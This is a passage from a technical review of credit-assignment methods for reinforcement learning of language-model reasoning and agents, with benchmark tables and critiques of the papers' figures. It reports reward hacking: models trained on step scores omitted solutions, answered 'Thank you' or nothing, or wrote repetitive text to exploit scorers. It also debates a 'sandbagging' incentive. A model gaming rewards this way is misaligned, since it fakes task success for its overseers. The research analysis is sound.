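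|---|---|---|
| Variance between thoughts | 0.0244 | 0.0043 |
| Variance between answers to one thought | 0.0376 | 0.0568 |
| Average error of the estimate, 1 answer | 0.079 | 0.115 |
| Average error of the estimate, 4 answers | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Ranking error, 1 answer | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Ranking error, 4 answers | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ranking error, 8 answers | 0.26 | 0.44 |

After training, averaging four answers cuts the noise variance to 0.014, which is still more than three times the variance between thoughts. By then the thoughts for one question are about equally good, so ranking them has little benefit, and the ranking is hardly better than chance. The top-ranked thought still gets the full +1.

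Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO, with HRPO, an earlier method for latent reasoning, and with GRPO-MA, which samples several answers after each piece of written reasoning. Each method had a budget of eight rollouts per question. The scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-MA | HRPO | Latent Thought Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
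| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 75.3 |

GRPO-MA's lead over GRPO with the larger, 7-billion-parameter model depends heavily on one odd result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GRPO scored 61.1% with the larger model and 81.8% with the smaller one. On the other four benchmarks, GRPO-MA led by only 0.2 points with the larger model, so these runs give almost no evidence that sampling several answers helps with ordinary written reasoning.

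The evidence for latent thoughts is better. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the two kinds of advantage with a single GRPO advantage, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 58.4% to 56.1% on MATH. With eight rollouts, two thoughts with four answers each reached 84.5% on GSM8K, while four thoughts with two answers each reached 82.5%. With 16 rollouts, four thoughts with four answers each did best, at 85.2%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and sampling error on GSM8K is about one point.

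### Restarting a failed attempt

The continuations can also serve as training data. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, a study from Meta, spend half of a budget of eight rollouts on fresh attempts and half on new continuations of one failed attempt:

1. The model writes its solutions as separate thoughts, at most 20 per solution.
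2. The training program takes a solution with a wrong answer and chooses one of its thoughts. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) tells the model that the answer was wrong and asks it for the number of the first erroneous thought.
3. The model writes four new continuations from just before that thought.
4. The program normalizes the rewards of the four fresh attempts and the four continuations separately. It trains the continuations but not the text they share.

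Before normalization, each continuation's advantage is its reward minus the success rate at the restart point. This equals the combined credit of all the steps after that point, so the method doesn't identify which of them mattered. It removes the noise from everything before the restart. It also trains more on states from failed attempts, so it departs from the exact policy gradient, which weights each state by how often the model reaches it.

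Samanta and colleagues use a theoretical result about an older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, to justify choosing the restart point. Let $q$ be the share of visited states in which some other action would be clearly better. An oracle that identifies these states multiplies the required number of samples by $q^2$ and the guaranteed improvement per update by about $1/q$. If one state in ten is improvable, the oracle reduces the required samples to a hundredth. The result covers a single update and assumes a perfect oracle.

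The model is far from perfect at choosing where to restart. In a coding experiment, Samanta and colleagues compared its restart points with the first errors found by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restart points came at or before the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from these points, compared with 16.3% from points after the error. Some of this difference may come from position alone, since an earlier restart lets the model redo more of the solution.

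The main experiments used 400 olympiad problems to train two models, with three runs per method. The table shows results on four of the ten benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| | Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
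| | Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| | Materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| | Physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. Random restarts were unreliable. For example, RRPO's CommonsenseQA score with OLMo had a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. But with Qwen, random restarts account for most of SRPO's lead over GRPO on the last three benchmarks in the table.

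The gains are largest far from the training data, which is strange. Training on mathematics did not improve Qwen's score on held-out olympiad problems, which was 26.0% before training and between 25.0% and 25.7% after training with GRPO, RRPO or SRPO. The 15-point gain on commonsense questions may come from better credit for reasoning steps, but the model may instead have learned to follow the step-by-step format or to state its answer properly.

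In the coding experiment, OLMo trained for one epoch on 383 programming problems. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO and ended higher, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. SRPO processed only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but training took 5.2 hours instead of 3.4 because the continuations can't start until a failed attempt is finished.

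Restarting from a failed attempt helps only if the model can sometimes succeed from that point. At the first training step, only 3.9% of continuations from failed attempts succeeded, and in 87.5% of groups all four continuations had the same outcome, so the model learned nothing from them. By the eleventh step, the success rate had risen to 12.5% and the share of groups with identical outcomes had fallen to 65.6%.

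### Letting the model correct its own step

On the hardest problems, the model can almost never sample a better step. *InT* (Intervention Training; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write one instead. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compares its failed solution with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement. The replacement is typically under 200 tokens long, while a complete solution averages nearly 7,000.

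Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They sampled 32 continuations per problem from each of several points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Reported success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098 |
| Just before the error | 31 | 0.073 |
| Just after the error | 29 | 0.071 |
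| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171 |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56 |

The paper describes the improvement in success rate from 0.071% to 1.56% as 22-fold, but the 0.071% is inconsistent with the reported number of problems solved. If the model solved 29 of 334 problems at least once in 32 tries each, its initial success rate was at least 0.27%, and the improvement was at most about sixfold. The number of problems solved still rose from 29 to 80, so the corrections clearly help, though much of that help comes from the reference solution.

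For training, Yang and colleagues kept the 1,076 problems, out of about 4,000, on which at least one of 32 continuations from the correction succeeded. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce its original text up to the error, followed by the correction, and then ran 400 steps of GRPO. In a test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once, but only 111 when the training text also included the successful continuation. Checking that each correction worked mattered much less. The model solved 196 problems without that filter, so most of the branching that makes resampling compute-intensive was optional here.

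The paper's overall averages include the reward on the training problems, but the averages below cover only the four test sets. Two of these are scored on single attempts and two on whether any of eight attempts succeeded. The second column gives single-attempt accuracy on the 40 olympiad problems from IMO-AnswerBench that Yang and colleagues used for testing.

| Training | Average of four test sets (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
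|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 11.7 |
| GRPO | 32.0 | 23.5 |
| GRPO with hints from reference solutions | 29.9 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's full rewrites, then GRPO | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| InT, then GRPO | 34.9 | 25.6 |

The abstract reports a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone provides 12 of them. InT's advantage over the other uses of reference solutions is more impressive, since it did better than GRPO alone on these averages and they all did worse. Yang and colleagues point out that InT's training text is mostly the model's own words, so fine-tuning on it disturbs the model less.

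### Mistakes that cost nothing

The InT measurements also show that resampling can miss errors when the model already has almost no chance of success. A comparison with the reference solution had identified an error in each attempt, but the model solved 31 problems when it continued from just before the error and 29 when it continued from just after, so the measured credit of the error is practically zero. A developer who used these measurements to locate errors would miss them all. Zero is still the right weight for the current update, since avoiding the error would hardly raise the success rate.

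A mistake can also look harmless because the model recovers from it. If the model misreads the third bar as 45 but usually looks at the chart again and corrects itself, its chance of success barely changes. As the model gets better at recovering during training, the same mistaken text can therefore receive credit closer to zero.

Correct steps can seem useless too. Suppose an accurate description of the chart leads to a right answer 70% of the time and a misreading 10% of the time, and the model describes the chart accurately in 95% of its rollouts. Its chance of success before it writes anything is 67%, so an accurate description gets a credit of only +0.03, while a misreading gets −0.57. The accurate description is essential to the answer, but it gets little credit because the model nearly always produces one. That small credit is sensible for training, since the model has little left to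 learn about describing the chart, but it is a poor guide to which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on.

Finally, the credit measures how often a step leads to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is true. Misreading the last two bars as 40 and 65 gets the same credit as describing them accurately, because both lead to 25. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

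## Estimating a reasoning step's worth without resampling

Sampling continuations from every step of a long response takes too much compute for most training runs. In *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), it took 100 GPU-hours for 30 AIME questions, with at most 40 segments per response. Methods that use less compute replace the continuations with a prediction. This can be the output of a separately trained scorer, the model's own probability of the correct answer, or a forecast of the final reward that the method then spreads over the text. Zhang treats such predictions as proxies for a step's contribution unless researchers have calibrated them against continuations or interventions.

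### Value functions and process reward models

PPO's value function predicts success when similar text led to success in past rollouts. This makes it unreliable when a small difference in the text decides the outcome, such as "second quarter" instead of "third quarter". Kazemnejad and colleagues found its predictions so poor on reasoning tasks that they replaced them with estimates from sampled continuations.

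The meaning of a process reward model's score depends on the labels it was trained on. If people label the steps, the score predicts whether a step is correct. If the labels come from sampled continuations, the score predicts how often the model that generated them succeeds from that point, which is the $p(s_k)$ of the previous section. The sampling then happens once, when developers build the dataset, instead of in every training batch. But the labels describe the model that generated the continuations, and the policy moves away from that model during training.

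*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Imitating human solutions gave wrong final answers on 22.3% of problems, and reinforcement learning on final answers alone gave 23.5%. Among solutions with a right answer, however, human raters found mistakes in the reasoning of 11.4% from the first model and 19.8% from the second. Both error rates fell when a scorer guided training and selected the final solutions. The results were similar whether the scorer learned from outcome labels (12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% flawed reasoning) or human step labels (12.9% and 3.8%). One reason may be that the scorer trained on outcomes agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcomes themselves. The study's reinforcement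 learning repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own best samples and did not use a policy gradient.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A process reward model trained on these labels was used to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

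Lightman and colleagues showed that a step scorer can choose well from a fixed set of solutions, but they did not use its scores to train the model that wrote those solutions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because, as DeepSeek found, it tends to exploit a trained scorer's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warn that step scorers share this problem.

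### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' labels and then used it for reinforcement learning. They trace much of the reward gaming to the usual practice of summing rewards. The table compares ways of combining a solution's step scores.

| Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
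| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The first solution has a higher sum than the second, although one of the first solution's steps is almost certainly wrong. Adding an easy step, such as restating the question, also raises the sum by 0.9, as in the third row. Lightman and colleagues had ranked solutions by the product, and other researchers had used the minimum, so training on the sum optimized a different quantity from those that had worked for selection.

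The method of Cheng and colleagues, PURE, trains on the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w,\\0&\text{if }t>w.\end{cases}$$

In the first solution, each of the three steps gets a return of 0.1, whereas summation gives them 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1, with the most credit going to the first step. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$ with $T=0.1$. This puts nearly all the weight on the worst step, so standard code that sums later rewards gives almost the same returns.

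Training on the sum collapsed after 25 steps. The scorer rated the general thinking at the start of a response highly, so the model learned to write such thinking and omit the solution. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The next table gives the benchmark averages, in percent. In the last column, a checker also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

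| Base model | Before training | Answer checker | Step scores | Step scores and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the runs with the checker to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. The largest gain in the table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's five-point lead over the checker, comes mostly from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition questions. On the other four benchmarks, its lead is 0.6 points, compared with about 3.5 points for the other two models.

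Using the minimum also has a weakness: it favors short responses, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the model eventually exploited the scorer, in one case from training step 270. It got high scores by answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer reading in order, so that each step's score can't reflect whether anything follows. The few checked answers prevented this exploitation, but training still failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began to produce long, repetitive responses with right answers. Neither the checker nor the scorer penalized the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

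### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe to add. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a form of step reward that never changes which policy is best. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. Any other form can change the best policy in some environments. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. With a potential, riding away costs exactly as much as riding back earns.

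The proof is short when $\gamma=1$. Suppose the true reward $R$ arrives at the end and the potential of a finished response is zero. Adding up the rewards from step $k$ onward cancels every intermediate potential and leaves

$$R-\Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

The potential before a step does not depend on the step, so it acts as a baseline in a policy gradient. Even a very inaccurate potential therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one reduces the noise. The best choice is close to the true chance of success, and when the potential equals that chance, $F$ is the credit from the previous section.

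A scorer's output could serve as $\Phi$, and an easy step that leaves the score at 0.7 would then earn nothing. But in episodes of finite length, the guarantee requires every final state to have zero potential, although $\Phi$ may change during training (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). If a scorer's 0.9 for the finished response stays in the total, it acts as a second outcome reward that the model can game. Training each step only on its own $F$ and ignoring later rewards is also risky, because any error in $\Phi$ then becomes an error in the step's credit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also departs from the theorem's conditions, so *TACO* (2026), which uses potentials for tool calls, describes the theorem as support for its design and not as a guarantee. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time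 bonus for a milestone can change which behavior is best, though it can't accumulate as a bonus for every step does.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, give up the guarantee on purpose, because they want shorter reasoning. They estimate $\Phi$ by interrupting the model at several points and making it answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, so some sampling remains. The discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 toward 0.9 as a segment gets longer, and the advantage of segment $k$ is

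$$A_k=R+0.3\,\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the state before the segment. At $\gamma_k=0.95$, a segment that makes no progress loses 0.04 inside the parentheses if the potential is 0.8, but only 0.005 if it is 0.1. Long-windedness therefore costs more once the model could already answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, three small models averaged 2.6 to 3.8 points more than with GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens.

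Ai and colleagues also criticize an earlier method, MRT, whose bonus is proportional to $R-\Phi(s_k)$. They argue that it encourages "sandbagging", in which the model gets into a bad position to earn more by recovering. In their notation, however, $\Phi(s_k)$ is the potential before the segment being trained with the bonus, so it is only a baseline and gives the model no reason, on average, to seek bad positions. The model would have a reason to do so if training added up the bonuses as rewards.

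### The answer's probability after each step

With a known answer, a method can do without both a scorer and sampling. It appends $a^*$ after each step and reads off how probable the model finds it, as the methods for rewarding whole pieces of reasoning do at the end. PDCR's process reward is a gain of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use such gains to decide which parts of a long response to shorten. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and computes

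$$\ell_k=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_k),\qquad u_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the $k$-th step and $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A step earns $u_k$ only for raising the answer's log-probability above its previous record, so a step that merely repairs earlier damage earns nothing.

A response of length $L$ that exceeds the median length of the group's correct responses, $L_{\text{target}}$, also gets a total penalty of $P=(L-L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$. SWAP divides this among the steps, giving larger shares to those with smaller gains:

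$$r_k=u_k-P\,w_k,\qquad w_k\propto e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau}.$$

Suppose the probability of "25" in the bar-chart question is 0.1 at the start, 0.3 after the description, 0.3 after the model repeats the description, 0.9 after the subtraction and 0.9 after a second check. The description and the subtraction each gain 1.1 in log-probability, and the other two steps gain nothing. With $\tau=1$ and a response 50% over the target length, the penalty is 0.06 for each useful step and 0.19 for each of the others. A token's process advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps. SWAP uses it alongside the ordinary outcome advantage, with a weight of 0.3, and only in responses with a correct answer.

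The next table shows the contribution of each part for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Outcome reward, length penalty on the whole response | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Step gains only | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Outcome reward and step gains | 45.7 | 6,613 |
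| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over the steps | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| SWAP | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Adding step gains to the outcome reward improved accuracy the most, while directing the penalty at low-gain steps mainly reduced token use. The accuracy gain may not hold for stronger models. With Qwen3-14B, plain GRPO averaged 77.4% and SWAP 77.6%, but SWAP's responses were 38% shorter.

Li and colleagues also tested the scores by having the model continue from points within 570 correct responses. When they deleted a high-scoring step and let the model continue, accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one. Then they sampled 16 continuations from before and after each step. Where the model had succeeded less than 25% of the time before the step, high-scoring steps raised the success rate by 29 points and low-scoring ones by 14.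 The 14-point rise suggests that the score misses some useful steps, although some increase is expected because the original responses were all correct.

Because $\ell_k$ measures how well the model could answer immediately, it can give too little credit to steps such as choosing a method or setting up an equation, which can make later success much more likely without making the answer any easier to state now. It can also give too much credit to a guess. If the model writes "the answer is probably 25" before working it out, the guess gets the gain and the derivation after it gets little. The interrupted answers in SHAPE have the same bias.

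### Hiding part of the reasoning

Masking asks whether the answer depends on a passage once the reasoning is complete. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace one span at a time with padding tokens and measure the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

$$I_k=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_{-k}),$$

where $z_{-k}$ is the reasoning without span $k$. The method rescales these values within each response to weights between 0.5 and 4, which multiply the ordinary advantage. Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and ran two controls, one with random weights and one that gave the important spans the lowest weights. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

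| Model | Uniform weights | Masking | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The methods rank as expected if the weights carry information, but the gain at the end of training is statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. Masking increased training time by 32% to 74%. It did not help in programming, where the best pass rate was 53.7% with masking and 54.2% without, perhaps because a program has no single short answer and the rules for finding spans match arithmetic.

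Masking can give misleading results when the text contains the same information twice. In one example from the paper, the line "36 − 10 + 2 = 28" has the lowest importance in the solution, 102, compared with 806 for a line that takes a sixth of 36. Khandoga and colleagues attribute the low score to the last subtraction being mechanical. But the next line repeats the result, so the model can still copy 28 when the calculation is masked. Padding in the middle of a text is also unlike anything in the model's training data, and part of a drop may come from this disruption. Masking longer spans did tend to produce larger drops.

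A more basic problem is that $a$ is the answer the model wrote, which may be wrong. In rollout 1 of the bar-chart example, hiding the accurate reading of the fourth bar would make the wrong answer, 5, less likely. The reading would count as important, and because the advantage is negative, a large weight would increase its penalty. Average importance was about the same in correct and incorrect responses.

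Ielanskyi and colleagues found that scores from leaving out a segment correlate strongly with the size of that segment's gradient. They conclude that weighting segments by these scores mostly repeats what gradient descent already does. The small gains in the table fit this conclusion. The harm from inverted weights doesn't contradict it, since inverted weights would reduce the influence of the segments with the largest gradients.

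### Showing the model the answer

Instead of hiding text from the answer, *GeneralThinker* shows the answer to the model and credits the reasoning tokens that become more probable as a result. Bayes' rule explains why this could work. If $p(a^*\mid\cdot)$ is the chance that the model eventually gives the right answer, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},a^*)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\frac{p(a^*\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(a^*\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

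The logarithm of the right side is the token's information, as Pang and Wang define it. Unlike SWAP's score, it takes into account reasoning that the model hasn't written yet, so it could credit a good plan.

The identity assumes that the model, when shown the answer, writes just as it does in rollouts that reach the answer without seeing it. A model with the answer in its prompt may skip the derivation or mention the answer early, which gives higher scores to tokens that suit someone who already knows the result. GeneralThinker also puts a frozen reference model in the denominator, so the score reflects any other change in the policy since training began. The method clips extreme values and prevents them from reversing the sign of the response's advantage, because uncontrolled token scores can destabilize training. It raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% in mathematics and science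 and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general benchmarks, compared with a reward for the whole response based on the answer's likelihood. Over half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from four more correct answers on AMC23.

### Redistributing the final reward

The methods so far add a step reward to the outcome reward or use it as a weight. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead moves the outcome reward itself to earlier steps. It trains a recurrent neural network to predict an episode's final reward, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. If the network predicted the chances of success given for rollout 1 in the previous section, the rewards would be the initial 0.5 and the credits listed there, which add up to the true reward of 0.

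As Ielanskyi and colleagues restate the theory, redistributing the reward across steps leaves the best policy unchanged if the step rewards always add up to the original reward. A redistribution is optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the remaining step rewards is zero. Each step reward then equals the change in the expected final reward, so an algorithm can evaluate a step without waiting for the outcome. With exact predictions, this matches potential-based shaping with $\Phi=p$, apart from the initial constant.

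RREDCoT applies the idea to reasoning and uses the language model itself as the predictor. It needs a reference solution $z^*$ as well as the answer, and gives segment $k$ a share of the reward

$$\sigma_k\propto\big[p(a^*\mid s_k)-p(a^*\mid s_{k-1})\big]+\big[p(z^*\mid s_k)-p(z^*\mid s_{k-1})\big].$$

The first difference is the gain from answering immediately, as in SWAP. The second is a proxy for the value of reasoning further, and it can credit a step that makes the reference solution more likely even when the model can't yet answer correctly. The estimates correlated fairly well with those from sampled continuations, especially late in a response. The next table gives percent accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps with responses of up to 25,000 tokens.

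| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 |

On two further mathematics benchmarks, RREDCoT led by about 2 points. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so the largest difference in the table amounts to fewer than two questions. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

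A single reference solution is poor evidence when a problem has several valid solutions. If the model chooses one that differs from the reference, $p(z^*)$ may fall even though the model is making progress. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be nonsensical, but they expect such cases to be rare in mathematics.

The published update also mishandles failed attempts because it multiplies $\sigma_k$ by the advantage of the whole response. In rollout 1, the accurate description makes 25 more likely, so its $\sigma_k$ is positive, and multiplying it by the negative advantage penalizes the description. Choosing the wrong quarter has a negative $\sigma_k$, so the product is positive and the update reinforces the mistake. The code may treat failed attempts differently. The theory also requires the shares to add up to 1, but in the main experiment Ielanskyi and colleagues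 divided them by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a smaller total whenever some are negative. In a smaller experiment, they kept all the shares positive and computed them from the model's own answer instead of the reference. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% on AMC23 and 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.5% and 36.6% for models that another group had trained with GRPO.

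## Several turns, tools and models before the final result

An agent pauses partway through its output for a response from a search engine, a website or another program, then continues. In an example from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model that could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia had to find out who would take the throne after the queen died.

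| Turn | The model writes | The search engine returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short reasoning and a query that repeats the question | Passages on the British succession, one naming Elizabeth II as sovereign |
| 2 | Short reasoning and a query for her heir apparent | Passages on heirs apparent and heirs presumptive |
| 3 | Short reasoning and the answer "Charles, Prince of Wales" | – |

### Leaving the tool's text out of the loss

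Let $l_k$ be what the model writes in turn $k$ and $f_k$ the reply. The probability of the whole exchange is

$$\pi_\theta(l_1\mid x)\,P(f_1\mid x,l_1)\,\pi_\theta(l_2\mid x,l_1,f_1)\,P(f_2\mid x,l_1,f_1,l_2)\,\pi_\theta(l_3\mid x,l_1,f_1,l_2,f_2).$$

The passages influence the next turn because the model reads them first, but their probabilities $P$ drop out of the policy gradient, as in Lambert's derivation.

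Training code has to enforce this. The exchange is stored as one long sequence, and the network computes a log-probability for every token in it, including those from the search engine. Wei and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens by multiplying the loss at those positions by zero. In their setup, a response and a reply can each have up to 500 tokens, so the mask may cover a large part of the sequence.

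Without the mask, a right answer would train the model to write encyclopedia passages about the succession, and a wrong answer would train it not to. More rollouts would not average this error out, because a baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero only for tokens that the policy sampled, and the policy did not sample these.

### Returning to an earlier state

The resampling methods restart an attempt by feeding its beginning back into the model. This works for the search task because a fixed copy of Wikipedia returns the same passages each time. A live search engine may return different passages, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Zhang distinguishes three things that researchers call replay: feeding the text in again, resuming the network's exact internal state in the middle of generation, and restoring a saved copy of the environment. Only restoring the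 environment brings back something like a half-filled shopping basket. If the text leaves out something that affects the outcome, the text alone may not determine whether an action helped or hurt.

Many methods for agents therefore avoid returning to earlier states. They reward turns as they happen, identify states that recur anyway, or train a value function.

### A reward for each turn

A search agent offers several things to reward along the way, such as a valid tool call or a useful passage. MT-GRPO, the first method of Wei and colleagues, normalizes these separately from the outcome. At turn $k$ it samples $G$ alternatives from the same state and compares their immediate rewards, which gives the turn an advantage $A^I_k$. The outcome has its own advantage $A^O$, and with $K$ turns all the tokens of turn $k$ get

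$$A_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,j-k}A^I_j+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^O.$$

Suppose the first query in the example has an advantage of −1, because its passages don't name an heir, and the second query and the outcome each have +1. With $\alpha=1$, the three turns get +1, +2 and +1. Apart from the normalization, this is the usual rule of training each part of the text on its own reward plus all later ones. With $\alpha=0.5$, they get −0.25, +1.5 and +1, so the update discourages the first query even though the second one built on its results.

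For $K$ turns, sampling $G$ alternatives at every turn before the last takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts. With groups of eight, that is 8 rollouts for two turns, 64 for three and about 134 million for ten. All rollouts in a group also need the same number of turns.

Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO only with two turns, one search and one answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and measured rewards on held-out questions.

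| Training | Reward for search results (maximum 0.5) | Exactly right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| GRPO, outcome rewards only | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, all rewards added up | 0.37 | 33.5 |
| MT-GRPO | 0.39 | 50.1 |

The last two models searched about equally well, so most of the gap between them arose in the final answer. MT-GRPO trains the answer on the outcome alone. Adding up the rewards also trains the answer on the quality of the search, which adds noise and, once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, bias. The outcome-only model stopped using the search tool and ended up scoring below the untrained model. But another Qwen2.5-7B model trained with GRPO on outcomes alone averaged 35.1% in the paper's later tests, so the first run is weak evidence about outcome rewards in general.

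The name "MT-GRPO" does not have a settled meaning. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses it for a scheme that copies the final reward to every turn before normalizing. If a group consists of a one-turn success and a three-turn failure, the mean reward is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, but all tokens in a rollout still share one advantage.

PPO needs no branching, because its value function supplies the comparison. In Wei and colleagues' version, MT-PPO, each turn's reward goes on the turn's last token. A language-model judge gives a search turn 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for useful passages, then deducts 0.1 for every search so far. Suppose the model makes two correctly formatted searches and only the second finds useful passages. The searches earn 0 and 0.2 and the answer earns 1, so the returns for the three turns are 1.2, 1.2 and 1. A fourth search can earn at most 0 by itself,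 which discourages the model from searching further.

The next table gives the share of exactly right answers for Qwen2.5-7B with at most four turns, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. For merged rewards, it gives the plain average of the seven scores, which is one point lower than the average the paper reports.

| Training | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO, outcome reward | 43.2 |
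| PPO, all rewards merged at the end | 41.9 |
| MT-PPO | 44.7 |
| Each turn as a separate training example, outcome reward | 33.5 |
| Each turn as a separate training example, its own reward | 29.3 |

The paper's 3.5% improvement over outcome rewards is relative and amounts to 1.5 points. The first two rows also come from other researchers' models, so the runs differ in more than where the reward is given. The bottom rows show a larger effect. Models trained with each turn as a separate example often earned high rewards for their searches and then answered badly.

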